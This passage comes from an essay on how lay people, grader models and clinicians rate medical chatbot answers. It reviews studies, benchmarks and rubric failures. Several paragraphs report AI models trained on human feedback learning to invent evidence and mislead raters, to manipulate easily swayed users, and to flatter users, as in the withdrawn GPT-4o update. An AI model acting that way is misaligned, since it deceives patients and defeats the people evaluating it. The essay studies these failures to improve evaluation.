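Newer models raise the subtler problem of choosing the best of several decent answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a forum for medical questions. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

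| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay raters: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay raters: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay raters: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

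The best and worst models were 0.54 points apart on the physicians' accuracy ratings but only 0.15 apart on the lay raters' trustworthiness ratings. The lay raters' instructions defined trustworthiness as whether an answer sounds "reliable and believable", so they were in effect rating how convincing it was. But they separated the models clearly on actionability, meaning whether an answer gives steps a person could take, and ranked them in the same order as the physicians did on accuracy. Their ratings for ease of understanding went in the opposite direction, so a developer who trained on those ratings alone would favour answers like Gemini's, which the physicians considered the least accurate and least complete.

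The study is very small. Most of the physicians were still in specialist training, and the lay raters were students and graduates with an average age of about 25. The reliability of each group's average score was only about 0.5. The Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of a single physician at about 0.16 and of a single lay rater at about 0.09. One rating from either group would therefore be of little use, but developers often collect only one judgment on each pair of answers.

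### Grader models that share lay people's taste

Replacing lay raters with a grader model doesn't necessarily remove their influence. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two OpenAI models answer each one. In each field, ten experts (dietitians or clinical psychologists) and ten lay people chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-4, acting as the grader model, judged the same pairs.

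| Agreement on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Grader model with lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| Grader model with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

The grader model matched the experts only a little more often than the 50% expected by chance. Instructing it to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with lay raters by the same amount. With 25 questions in each field, the difference between 80% and 64% is four questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

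The written explanations make the result more convincing. The experts objected to harmful advice that the grader model didn't flag, such as an answer about diabetes that failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. The grader also tended to rate longer answers as clearer, while psychologists worried that too much detail would confuse or frighten a client. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's judgments resemble lay people's because its developers trained it largely on lay preferences. They didn't test that explanation, but if it is right, a developer could reproduce lay judgments of medical answers without hiring lay raters.

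### What training on such ratings rewards

A reward model trained on ratings from people who judge tone better than truth can learn to score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one. In an invented example, lay raters choose the correct answer 52% of the time when two answers sound equally sure, and the surer-sounding answer 70% of the time when both are equally correct. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, correctness then adds ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08 points, to an answer's score, while a sure tone adds 0.85. If the two effects simply add up, the reward model will predict that raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 68% of the time. Adding more lay raters would make the estimate of this preference more precise but would not reduce the preference.

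Training also favours whatever is easiest to change. A little training can make every reply sound confident, but even a thousand preferences between replies won't teach a model about a drug interaction that none of them mentions.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect outside medicine. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a small open model that read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The training rewards came from a model built from human judgments. The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

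Training raised the share of answers that people accepted by 6 or 9 percentage points, depending on which human judgments the reward model had learned from, but the share that were correct barely changed. With one reward model, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, and with the other, the share rose from 47% to 70%. The trained model had begun to invent evidence, quote selectively and defend wrong answers with consistent arguments.

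A parallel experiment on computer programs raised approval by 14 points, again with little gain in correctness. The researchers based the reward on passing two very simple tests, meant to imitate how people check code, so the experiment is weaker evidence about human feedback.

The passage experiment may also exaggerate the danger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the model, Llama 2, could process only 4,096 at once. It probably missed part of many passages, which would have made a persuasive argument easier to learn than a correct answer. A current model that can find the right answer is less likely to learn to argue for a wrong one. But training still rewards right and wrong answers equally when raters can't tell them apart.

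Later studies examined flattery and manipulation rather than wrong answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average approval score would barely reflect the harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people discussing personal conflicts with an AI rated sycophantic replies, which took their side, as better and more trustworthy.

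OpenAI had already released a model with this fault in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Someone who doubts that they need their blood pressure tablets might well like such an assistant.

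OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but it didn't isolate the effect of the clicks. Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision. The case shows that a company can let users' approval outweigh a warning from its own experts, but it doesn't show that doctors would have caught the problem, because those testers specialised in how models behave and weren't clinicians.

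In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help where bad advice eventually disappoints people. It would help less with the 72-year-old, who might be satisfied for years with a decision that turned out well only by luck.

### Satisfied patients and antibiotics

Doctors have faced similar pressure for decades, and antibiotics are the best-studied case. Martinez and colleagues reported in 2018 on 8,437 video or phone consultations for coughs, colds and similar infections in the United States. Patients gave the doctor five stars after 91% of consultations that ended with an antibiotic, 86% that ended with another prescription and 73% that ended with no prescription. Patients may have been rewarding doctors mainly for giving them something, since other prescriptions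 were associated with most of the same increase in five-star ratings.

The pattern is weaker across whole practices. Ashworth and colleagues compared nearly all general practices in England in 2016 and found that those prescribing a quarter fewer antibiotics tended to rank three to six percentile points lower on patient satisfaction. Neither study assigned antibiotics at random, so differences between patients or doctors could explain part of the gap in satisfaction.

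A 1999 study by Mangione-Smith and colleagues covered ten paediatricians and 306 parents. When the doctors thought a child's illness was viral, they prescribed antibiotics 62% of the time if they believed the parent wanted them, and 7% of the time if they didn't. Yet parents who expected antibiotics and didn't get them were no less satisfied than other parents. Their satisfaction depended on whether the doctor had communicated as they had hoped. In a follow-up study, parents who didn't get the antibiotics they expected were happier if the doctor told them what to do if the child didn't improve.

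Someone with a cold may give a low rating to a reply that refuses antibiotics because the refusal made him angry, or because the reply didn't tell him what else he could do for his sore throat. A developer who trains on the score alone may produce an assistant that recommends antibiotics because people want them. If the developer also asks raters what was missing, the assistant could still refuse antibiotics but add advice on pain relief and on when to see a doctor.

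### What only ordinary users can show

A clinician can guess whether a reply will make sense to a frightened person with no medical training, but the surest way to find out is to show it to such people. Only they can say whether it addressed their worries. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test without lay people can miss.

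Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four more doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search. Participants said what care they would seek and which conditions they had considered.

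Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

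Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 people added any later. Two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

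The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as people named one at the end. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. A physician grading the transcripts might have given the model credit for mentioning meningitis, even though the person did not name it at the end.

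Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, and these simulated patients chose the right care 57% of the time. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to those of real people. A grader model that plays a confused patient is therefore a poor substitute for a real patient.

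People's opinions of the models were just as misleading. After the test, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend AI for medical purposes, although they had chosen no better. A developer who relied on these opinions would have left GPT-4o unchanged, despite the problem evident in users' choices.

The participants acted out scenarios without real pain or fear, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Today's models are much stronger, and one that asks how a headache started would avoid some of these mistakes. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on benchmarks but left open whether their users would do better too, which needs a new test with real people.

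### Crowd workers, patients and carers

Lay raters differ widely in what they know. Crowd workers, who are paid to judge answers to other people's questions, can report whether the wording is clear and what they would do next. They are easy to recruit in large numbers and may resemble someone reading about a problem for the first time, but they have no worry of their own for the answer to address. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that their participants lacked a patient's prior knowledge and had no emotional stake in the reply.

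Someone who lives with the condition can judge more of the answer. A person who has taken warfarin for years knows how regular blood tests fit around a job, and may notice that a reply about diet ignores what people on the drug actually eat. They can also say which warnings frightened them needlessly when they were first diagnosed. Experience doesn't make them reliable judges of whether a treatment works, as shown by the heart patients who wrongly believed their procedure would prevent a heart attack. Long experience can also make jargon seem easy, so a recently diagnosed patient is a better choice than someone diagnosed years ago for testing whether a newcomer would understand a reply.

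Carers are good judges of whether they could carry out the advice. The daughter who asked about ibuprofen would have to know which painkillers are in the house, and might need to decide at night whether her father's headache is an emergency. She is a less reliable judge of what he values. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies and found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted what treatment a patient would want 68% of the time. Most of the scenarios concerned serious illness, so the figure may not apply to everyday decisions, but it is low enough that a carer's approval shouldn't stand in for the patient's.

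Unlike crowd workers, people who click thumbs-up in a chatbot asked the question themselves and care about the answer. But few users click, and a click doesn't show whether the user is a patient, a carer or a student writing an essay. Developers could learn a good deal by asking users which they are.

### Making better use of lay people

The simplest remedy is to ask lay raters only what they can answer. Singhal and colleagues partly did this by limiting lay raters to relevance and helpfulness. But even "helpful" is too broad, because false advice seems helpful to anyone who believes it. More specific questions could ask whether any sentence was confusing, whether the reply dealt with the main worry, and what the reader would do next. Raters' general liking for the reply may still influence each answer. The ease-of-understanding scores that Afolabi and colleagues collected also show that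 a reply can score well on a narrow question by leaving things out, so a developer would have to make sure that replies can't gain points for clarity by omitting necessary content.

A second remedy is to give raters the means to check answers. The people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had the whole passage, but they had only three minutes to read perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about fifteen. The correct answers for that test came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit. So ordinary people can verify a claim when the evidence is in a text they have time to read. Medical evidence is harder to check because a reader also has to know whether a trial was sound and whether it applies to, say, a 72-year-old. If nobody opens the references in a reply, they may only make it look more reliable.

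Showing raters the best case against an answer may help more. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a passage, using quotations that a program checked against the text. People who read the debate but couldn't see the passage chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who read no debate. Few medical questions can be answered from a single text, so the gain might be smaller in medicine.

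Clinicians could also annotate the answers before lay people see them. If a note explained the risk of bleeding, few people would choose the warm but dangerous reply to the warfarin question. The note should give the reason, not just a doctor's approval. In another experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers said a doctor had written them, so a doctor's name can raise trust without giving the rater any information about the content. Once raters have read such notes, their judgment of accuracy mostly repeats the clinician's, so a developer shouldn't count it as a second opinion. Their judgment of what matters becomes more useful because they now know the risks. Annotating every reply would be slow, but a clinician could write one page of facts about blood thinners and reuse it for hundreds of replies.

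The most promising change is to test what people understood instead of asking whether they liked the reply. Self-reported understanding is a weak measure, and it hardly varied in the main experiment by Shekar and colleagues. It averaged 4.48 out of 5 for the low-accuracy answers and 4.58 for the accurate ones. For the 72-year-old's question, a developer could ask readers how many people in 100 have a stroke with and without the drug, and which signs of bleeding need urgent care. Clinicians would decide the correct answers once, and the developer could then test many versions of the reply on lay readers.

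Such tests needn't cost much. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, for 2,400 responses. Szymanski and colleagues gave each of their 20 experts a $75 gift card for judging 25 pairs of answers. Human readers are too slow to score every reply during training, but developers could collect enough results to train a reward model on what people understood.

An assistant trained that way might repeat the points on the test and neglect the rest, so the questions would need to change often. They would also need to cover what the reply leaves out. Readers of Reply A, for example, will pass easily unless the test covers bleeding as well as strokes.

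## Which clinicians should judge, and what their rubrics miss

Someone with clinical training has to write the answer key for a test of what lay readers understood. For the 72-year-old's question about blood thinners, a developer could hire a cardiologist, a family doctor, a pharmacist or a nurse who runs a blood-thinner clinic. All four are licensed, but they know different things about her problem, and one might mark another's advice as wrong.

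### What qualifies a clinician to judge

A licence is weak evidence that a clinician will prefer the safer of two answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 26,804 comparisons by at least 736 clinicians in 28 countries, who didn't know which model had written each answer. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for unsafe or misleading content. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, came first in the comparisons, yet 18% of its harmlessness scores were negative, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which came near the bottom.

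The models didn't all answer the same questions, so these rates can't be used to rank them for safety. In individual comparisons, length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than harmlessness and accuracy did. Elhassan and colleagues treat the first three as surface features, which is debatable for completeness, because an answer that leaves out a warning can do serious harm. The clinicians had evidently noticed the faults, since they gave the negative scores themselves, but they gave those faults less weight when asked which answer was better overall. Developers should therefore ask about safety separately, even when every rater is a doctor.

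A rater's specialty matters too. The clinicians found few failures in general surgery or endocrinology, but they marked 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms as harmful or inaccurate. A rater who can't read electrocardiograms could easily miss such errors. Matching raters to the topic has a drawback, though, because doctors who perform a procedure tend to approve of it more often than other doctors do. For the 72-year-old's question, a sensible pair of raters would be a cardiologist and a family doctor who looks after patients on the drug.

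Doctors may also be the wrong judges of some answers. A pharmacist may be quicker to spot an interaction between a supplement and warfarin, and a nurse may know which instructions patients struggle to follow at home. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) tested five models and Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases covering 12 areas of nursing competency. Panels of physicians rated the answers, although much of the work was nursing. They also rated whether each answer suited its context, which would be hard for a rater unfamiliar with the setting. For example, a plan that depends on a same-day scan may work well in Boston but not at a clinic without a scanner.

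The evidence on seniority is less clear. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two groups of Chinese physicians apply the same criteria to the same answers. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, who are still in specialist training. The other had 45, all more senior. Agreement between the groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model had written the answers, where 1 means complete agreement. It was lowest for models whose answers were often plausible but left an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan implicit. The study didn't compare two equally senior groups, so its results don't show how much of the disagreement came from differences in experience.

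### Three ways to set the standard

HealthBench, NOHARM and ClinConsensus are benchmarks in which clinicians set the standard once and a grader model applies it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) introduces NOHARM. The HealthBench details below come from Zheng and colleagues' comparison of HealthBench with their own benchmark.

| | HealthBench | NOHARM | ClinConsensus |
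|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who set the standard | 262 | 29 | 141 |
| Cases | 5,000 conversations, largely generated by models | 100 consultations based on real ones, plus 1,000 variants | 2,500 cases from Chinese practice |
| What the physicians supplied | 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation | Ratings of 4,249 possible actions | 30 yes-or-no criteria per case |
| Weight of a serious error | Set by the points on the criterion, if one covers it | 24 times that of a mild error | The same as any other missed criterion |

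HealthBench adds up positive and negative points, so good content can make up for bad. If a conversation has 40 possible points, an answer that earns 30 and loses 10 for a dangerous suggestion scores 50%, the same as a safe but less complete answer that earns 20. A developer who sees only the average score can't tell these answers apart.

In NOHARM, physicians rated actions instead of answers. Its cases began as questions that primary care doctors at Stanford wrote to specialists. Eight language models generated 17,278 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, and a physician merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 on a modified version of the RAND/UCLA scale without seeing each other's ratings. A rating's distance from 5 shows how severe the harm could be, so leaving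 out an action rated 9 or carrying out one rated 1 could cause severe harm.

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. If two do and the third calls it moderate, it counts as moderate and its weight falls from 24 to 8. Wu and colleagues adopted the rule because judgments of severe harm are noisy, and it does prevent one alarmist from distorting the scores. But it also allows one rater who hasn't recognised a danger to overrule two who have. Suppose each physician independently recognises a truly severe danger 80% of the time. All three will recognise it only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), whereas at least two will recognise it 90% of the time.

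In one of the published cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 cancelled her next dose and referred her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a cautious second attempt, citing her wishes and the lack of alternatives. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger, and they may well be right about the medical risk. But physicians' ratings of benefit and harm don't record how much risk she would accept for a chance of living longer.

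ClinConsensus shows how much of a standard can be local. Physicians drew on a list of 73 general criteria when writing the criteria for each case. The list puts Chinese guidelines first, East Asian ones next, and European and American ones later. Under its criteria, assistants should not suggest drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved, should avoid words such as "miracle drug" that break advertising law, and should direct patients to the right level of hospital. American physicians probably wouldn't write these criteria, and an assistant that followed them in Ohio would sometimes give bad advice. Some of the criteria protect patients and others mainly keep the developer within the law, but all those used in a rubric have the same weight.

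Zheng and colleagues also changed how the points add up, because an answer can collect many small successes and still omit what matters. An answer that meets s of the 30 criteria earns

credit = max(0, s − 9) / 21

so meeting 9 criteria earns nothing, 10 earns about 5% and 20 earns 52%. The minimum of 10 comes from a sample of 285 cases in which physicians wrote their own answers and met an average of 10.2 criteria. The threshold therefore reflects what these doctors typically wrote, and nobody has shown that an answer is safe once it passes. Since all the criteria count equally, an answer could meet 20 of them and miss the one about calling an ambulance.

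### When different standards pick different winners

The choice of standard can affect which product a hospital buys. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are AI tools built for clinicians, and hospitals have to decide whether such tools give better answers than general chatbots. In June 2026 Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that found the general models ahead. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives these scores out of 100:

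| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 94.2 | 97.4 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| HealthBench | 88 | 79.3 | 77 | 62.6 | 61.3 |

Peer reviewers worried that the general models might have seen the answers during training, and that this would also bias the AI models grading the test. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers responded by adding 100 questions based on physicians' real queries. Three physicians from a pool of 12 assessed each answer without knowing its source, ranking the answers on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The general models again beat the clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

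NOHARM produced the opposite ranking. The four clinical tools it tested, which search medical literature or guidelines before answering, had the lowest rates of potentially severe error. As a group, they also beat the four best general models, whether or not those models received a prompt asking for a complete answer.

Newer general models can't explain the reversal, since NOHARM tested some that were more recent than those in the *Nature Medicine* study. Updates to the clinical tools might partly explain it. The tasks also differed. NOHARM required a full plan for a patient and penalised every important omission, while many questions doctors type into a chatbot need only a short answer. UpToDate's owner said that refusing to answer vague or risky questions, as its tool does, may be safer, according to The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*. Refusals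 could lower a tool's ranking when physicians assess completeness, but they would probably be less common in NOHARM because the researchers had added missing details to the cases.

Scoring is another possible explanation. NOHARM's grader checks for particular actions and gives no credit for prose. Physicians ranking whole answers can be swayed by the writing, and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that this would favour general models because they are more fluent.

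A third study suggests that this explanation, though plausible, is incomplete. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared whole answers side by side without knowing their source, so fluency could have influenced them too. Each physician judged questions in their own specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 21.1 points. Longer answers tended to do better on accuracy, and GPT-5.5's were usually shorter. But length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

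OpenEvidence had a stake in the result. The company sent out the surveys and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers worked for it. The 620 main questions came from its users, and about half of the raters had accounts with it. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin. The company accuses the NYU team of a conflict of interest, saying the team had asked for access to its system for an in-house product and been refused. Oermann's team stands by the study and its disclosures.

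Both studies also used questions from HealthBench, so their results can be compared more closely. In the *Nature Medicine* study, AI graders scored OpenEvidence well below the general models. In Feng and colleagues' study, specialists who compared answers rated it 14.1 points ahead on accuracy. AI grading alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because AI judges that compared answers directly for Feng and colleagues also tended to put OpenEvidence first. HealthBench's criteria may explain it, but so may the samples of questions or changes to the products between the two studies. Researchers could test this by having the same specialists score one set of answers both against the criteria and by direct comparison. Until someone does, a hospital should give little weight to either ranking and test the tools on questions from its own staff.

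Rankings also go out of date. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) left HealthBench out of its index of medical AI because the test didn't separate the eight models tested well enough. Even a benchmark with excellent criteria may be of little help in choosing between models that meet most of the same ones.

### Errors that don't change the score

The warfarin rubric described earlier gave points for explaining the bleeding risk, naming a safer painkiller and saying when a headache needs emergency care. Suppose an answer does all three but tells the daughter to give her father 10 grams of paracetamol at once, about ten times the usual maximum single dose. It would still score 18 out of 18, because the physician who wrote the rubric didn't think to include a criterion for the safer drug's dose.

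Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They had a model insert a single error into each of a set of answers by o3, an OpenAI model, changing nothing else. The errors came from a list of 13 types, such as wrong doses, missed drug conflicts and invented studies. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored both versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks.

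The most common result on all three was a tie. Farrow and colleagues gave each pair 1 if the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the altered answer scored higher, then averaged these values. A rubric that always detected the error would get 1, and one that never did would get about 0.5. HealthBench did best, with 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions, was close to 0.5. It has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in the HealthBench sample, so an error is less likely to affect one of them.

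These figures show which kinds of mistakes rubrics are likely to miss, but not how often they miss real ones, because a model chose the inserted errors and the original answers may have contained errors of their own. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types, and for six types the scores distinguished the two answers no better than chance. Rubrics often covered wrong treatments and failures to send someone for urgent care, which physicians expect to see. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, were among the errors they missed most, even though the clinical reviewers had agreed strongly that those errors mattered.

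Physicians can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way it could be wrong. A paracetamol dose could be ten times too high, or right for a healthy adult but wrong for someone with liver disease. The answer could also recommend an unrelated drug. A general criterion such as "contains no medical errors" would cover all of these, but the grader model has to recognise each error from its own knowledge. In the experiment, general criteria did worse than criteria written for the specific question (0.54 against 0.61).

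Naming the type of error in advance helps. When Farrow and colleagues added criteria for the types on their list, the grader caught many more of the inserted errors:

| Type of error | Example | Caught with a criterion for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Citing a study that doesn't exist | 90.6% |
| Over-triage | Sending someone with a tension headache to the emergency department | 86.4% |
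| Wrong treatment | Recommending surgery that the evidence doesn't support | 61.8% |

These rates make the grader look better than it is, because the researchers knew which errors they had inserted. The grader also wrongly marked real studies as invented, especially recent ones that weren't in its training data.

Answers that score higher on a rubric can also contain more false statements. For *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) had cancer doctors in specialist training write criteria for 282 questions from patients and families who had contacted a pancreatic cancer helpline. Of the 22 models tested, o3 scored highest, at 82.3%, but it made factual errors more often than other OpenAI models in the test, including GPT-4o, which had errors in only 6% of its answers. An answer that includes more information can meet more criteria, but it also has more chances to be wrong. A developer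 who trains a model on rubric scores alone may therefore get longer, more complete answers with more mistakes.

Even a careful clinician may fail to put their own judgment into a rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians compare notes written by an AI tool, choose the best and worst for each case, and then write criteria. A rubric passed only if a grader model using it consistently scored the clinician's best note above their worst. The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and 3,060 passed. Some that didn't pass may have been rough drafts, but the check takes little effort and any developer could use it.

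Two clinicians' rubrics can both pass the check and still rank notes differently. In the later versions of the tool, when two clinicians wrote rubrics for the same case, the rubrics' rankings of ten notes had a correlation of about 0.4. Ignoring ties, they put about 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. By then most notes scored near the top, so small differences could change their order. Still, a developer who hires one clinician per case is partly measuring that clinician's taste.

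### Judging a model that outperforms the rater

Wu and colleagues also gave NOHARM cases to 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote plans for six patients. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two, a chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the other two. The researchers graded the plans the same way as the models' answers. Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still below many of the AI systems working alone.

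A doctor who writes a worse plan than a model may not be the right person to grade the model. Recognising a good plan is usually easier than writing one. For example, a physician who forgot to order a test may see at once why it belongs in the plan. But the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had shown them. Some may have disagreed with the advice or thought it too obvious to write down, and the grader was strict about anything left implicit. Others may not have seen why the advice mattered, and might have given the model no credit for it if asked to grade.

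In ClinConsensus, physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria on a sample of cases, while the 11 models' answers met between 40% and 52% across the whole benchmark. The sets of cases differed, and physicians graded the human answers while a stricter AI grader assessed the models'. The models may have been better, or the criteria may reward a thoroughness that physicians don't think worth writing down. In the second case, the benchmark scores models on something physicians don't do themselves.

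One response is to find raters with more expertise. NOHARM's cases were questions that generalists had found hard enough to refer to specialists, so we can't infer from the generalists' low scores how well specialists would judge. Specialists also set the standard, but Wu and colleagues didn't have individual specialists write plans under the same conditions, so some models may already outperform individual specialists too. Specialist panels could then become less useful as models improve, particularly for rare conditions where few people are qualified to serve.

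The generalists still suggested appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone. So a rater doesn't have to outperform the model to catch some of its mistakes, as long as the rater makes different ones.

Raters need less knowledge of their own when they check claims against sources. A family doctor who has never prescribed a drug can still look up its dose. But checking takes time, and the physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison, barely enough to read two answers and score them on five points.

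Software can do some of the searching. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs in which the rubric had given both answers the same score, and had a program split the answers into separate claims and look for evidence on each. The program flagged about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, but a clinician who had to investigate them all would soon lose patience.

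Zhao and colleagues counted a claim as false only if two models from different companies both rejected it after searching the web. When people checked 100 answers, the method had a false positive rate of 5.8% and a false negative rate of 3.2%. That is accurate enough to help decide which answers a clinician should read first, at least for pancreatic cancer. Two models can still make the same mistake, so clinicians should also check a random sample of the answers in which neither model rejected a claim.

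Judging single actions may be the best way to keep clinicians useful as models improve. A physician who rates "start nitrofurantoin for five days" for a particular patient doesn't have to compare long, persuasive answers, so their style can't sway the rating. The developer can also reuse the rating for every model that suggests the same drug for that patient. In NOHARM, the three physicians' ratings differed by at most two points for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions.

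A list of actions can still have gaps. NOHARM scores only the recommendations that match an action on its list, so a model isn't penalized for a dangerous suggestion that isn't listed, or given credit for a better treatment that nobody thought to include. With about 42 actions per case, the list covers much more than a typical rubric, but as models' recommendations diverge from those of the eight models that helped write it, they will fall outside the list more often. Developers could collect the unmatched recommendations and send them to the panel for rating. Clinicians' time is most useful there because no earlier judgment covers those recommendations.

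## What disagreement between clinicians means

The physicians who rated single actions for NOHARM rarely differed by much, but clinicians who judge a whole answer often reach opposite verdicts. In an invented example, ten clinicians read Reply A, which recommends the blood thinner to the 72-year-old. Each marks whether the reply gives her appropriate advice. Five say yes and five say no, and each of the five who say no has a different reason:

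| Why the clinician said no | Source of the disagreement | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Read too fast and thought the reply advised against the drug | A slip | Correction |
| Fails almost any reply that doesn't tell the user to see a doctor | A consistently strict rater | Calibration |
| Pictured a woman who had already had a stomach bleed | Missing information | A better question |
| Thinks the trials enrolled healthier people, so she may bleed more than the reply assumes | Unsettled evidence | Reported uncertainty |
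| Accepts the figures but thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke | Different values | The patient's choice |

Calibration means adjusting for a rater's general tendency, either by training raters on shared examples or by correcting their scores. The wrong remedy can do harm. Correcting for the clinician's dread of bleeding discards a view that the woman may share. A developer who mistakes the misreading for medical uncertainty may teach the assistant to hedge about advice that the clinician who misread it never disputed.

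Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, review earlier ways of sorting expert disagreement. One separates disagreements by cause: incompetence, ideology or self-interest; gaps in information; and different definitions of the problem. A developer who has only ten yes-or-no marks can't apply any such scheme, because doing so requires knowing the experts' reasons.

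### Where the disagreement in HealthBench lies

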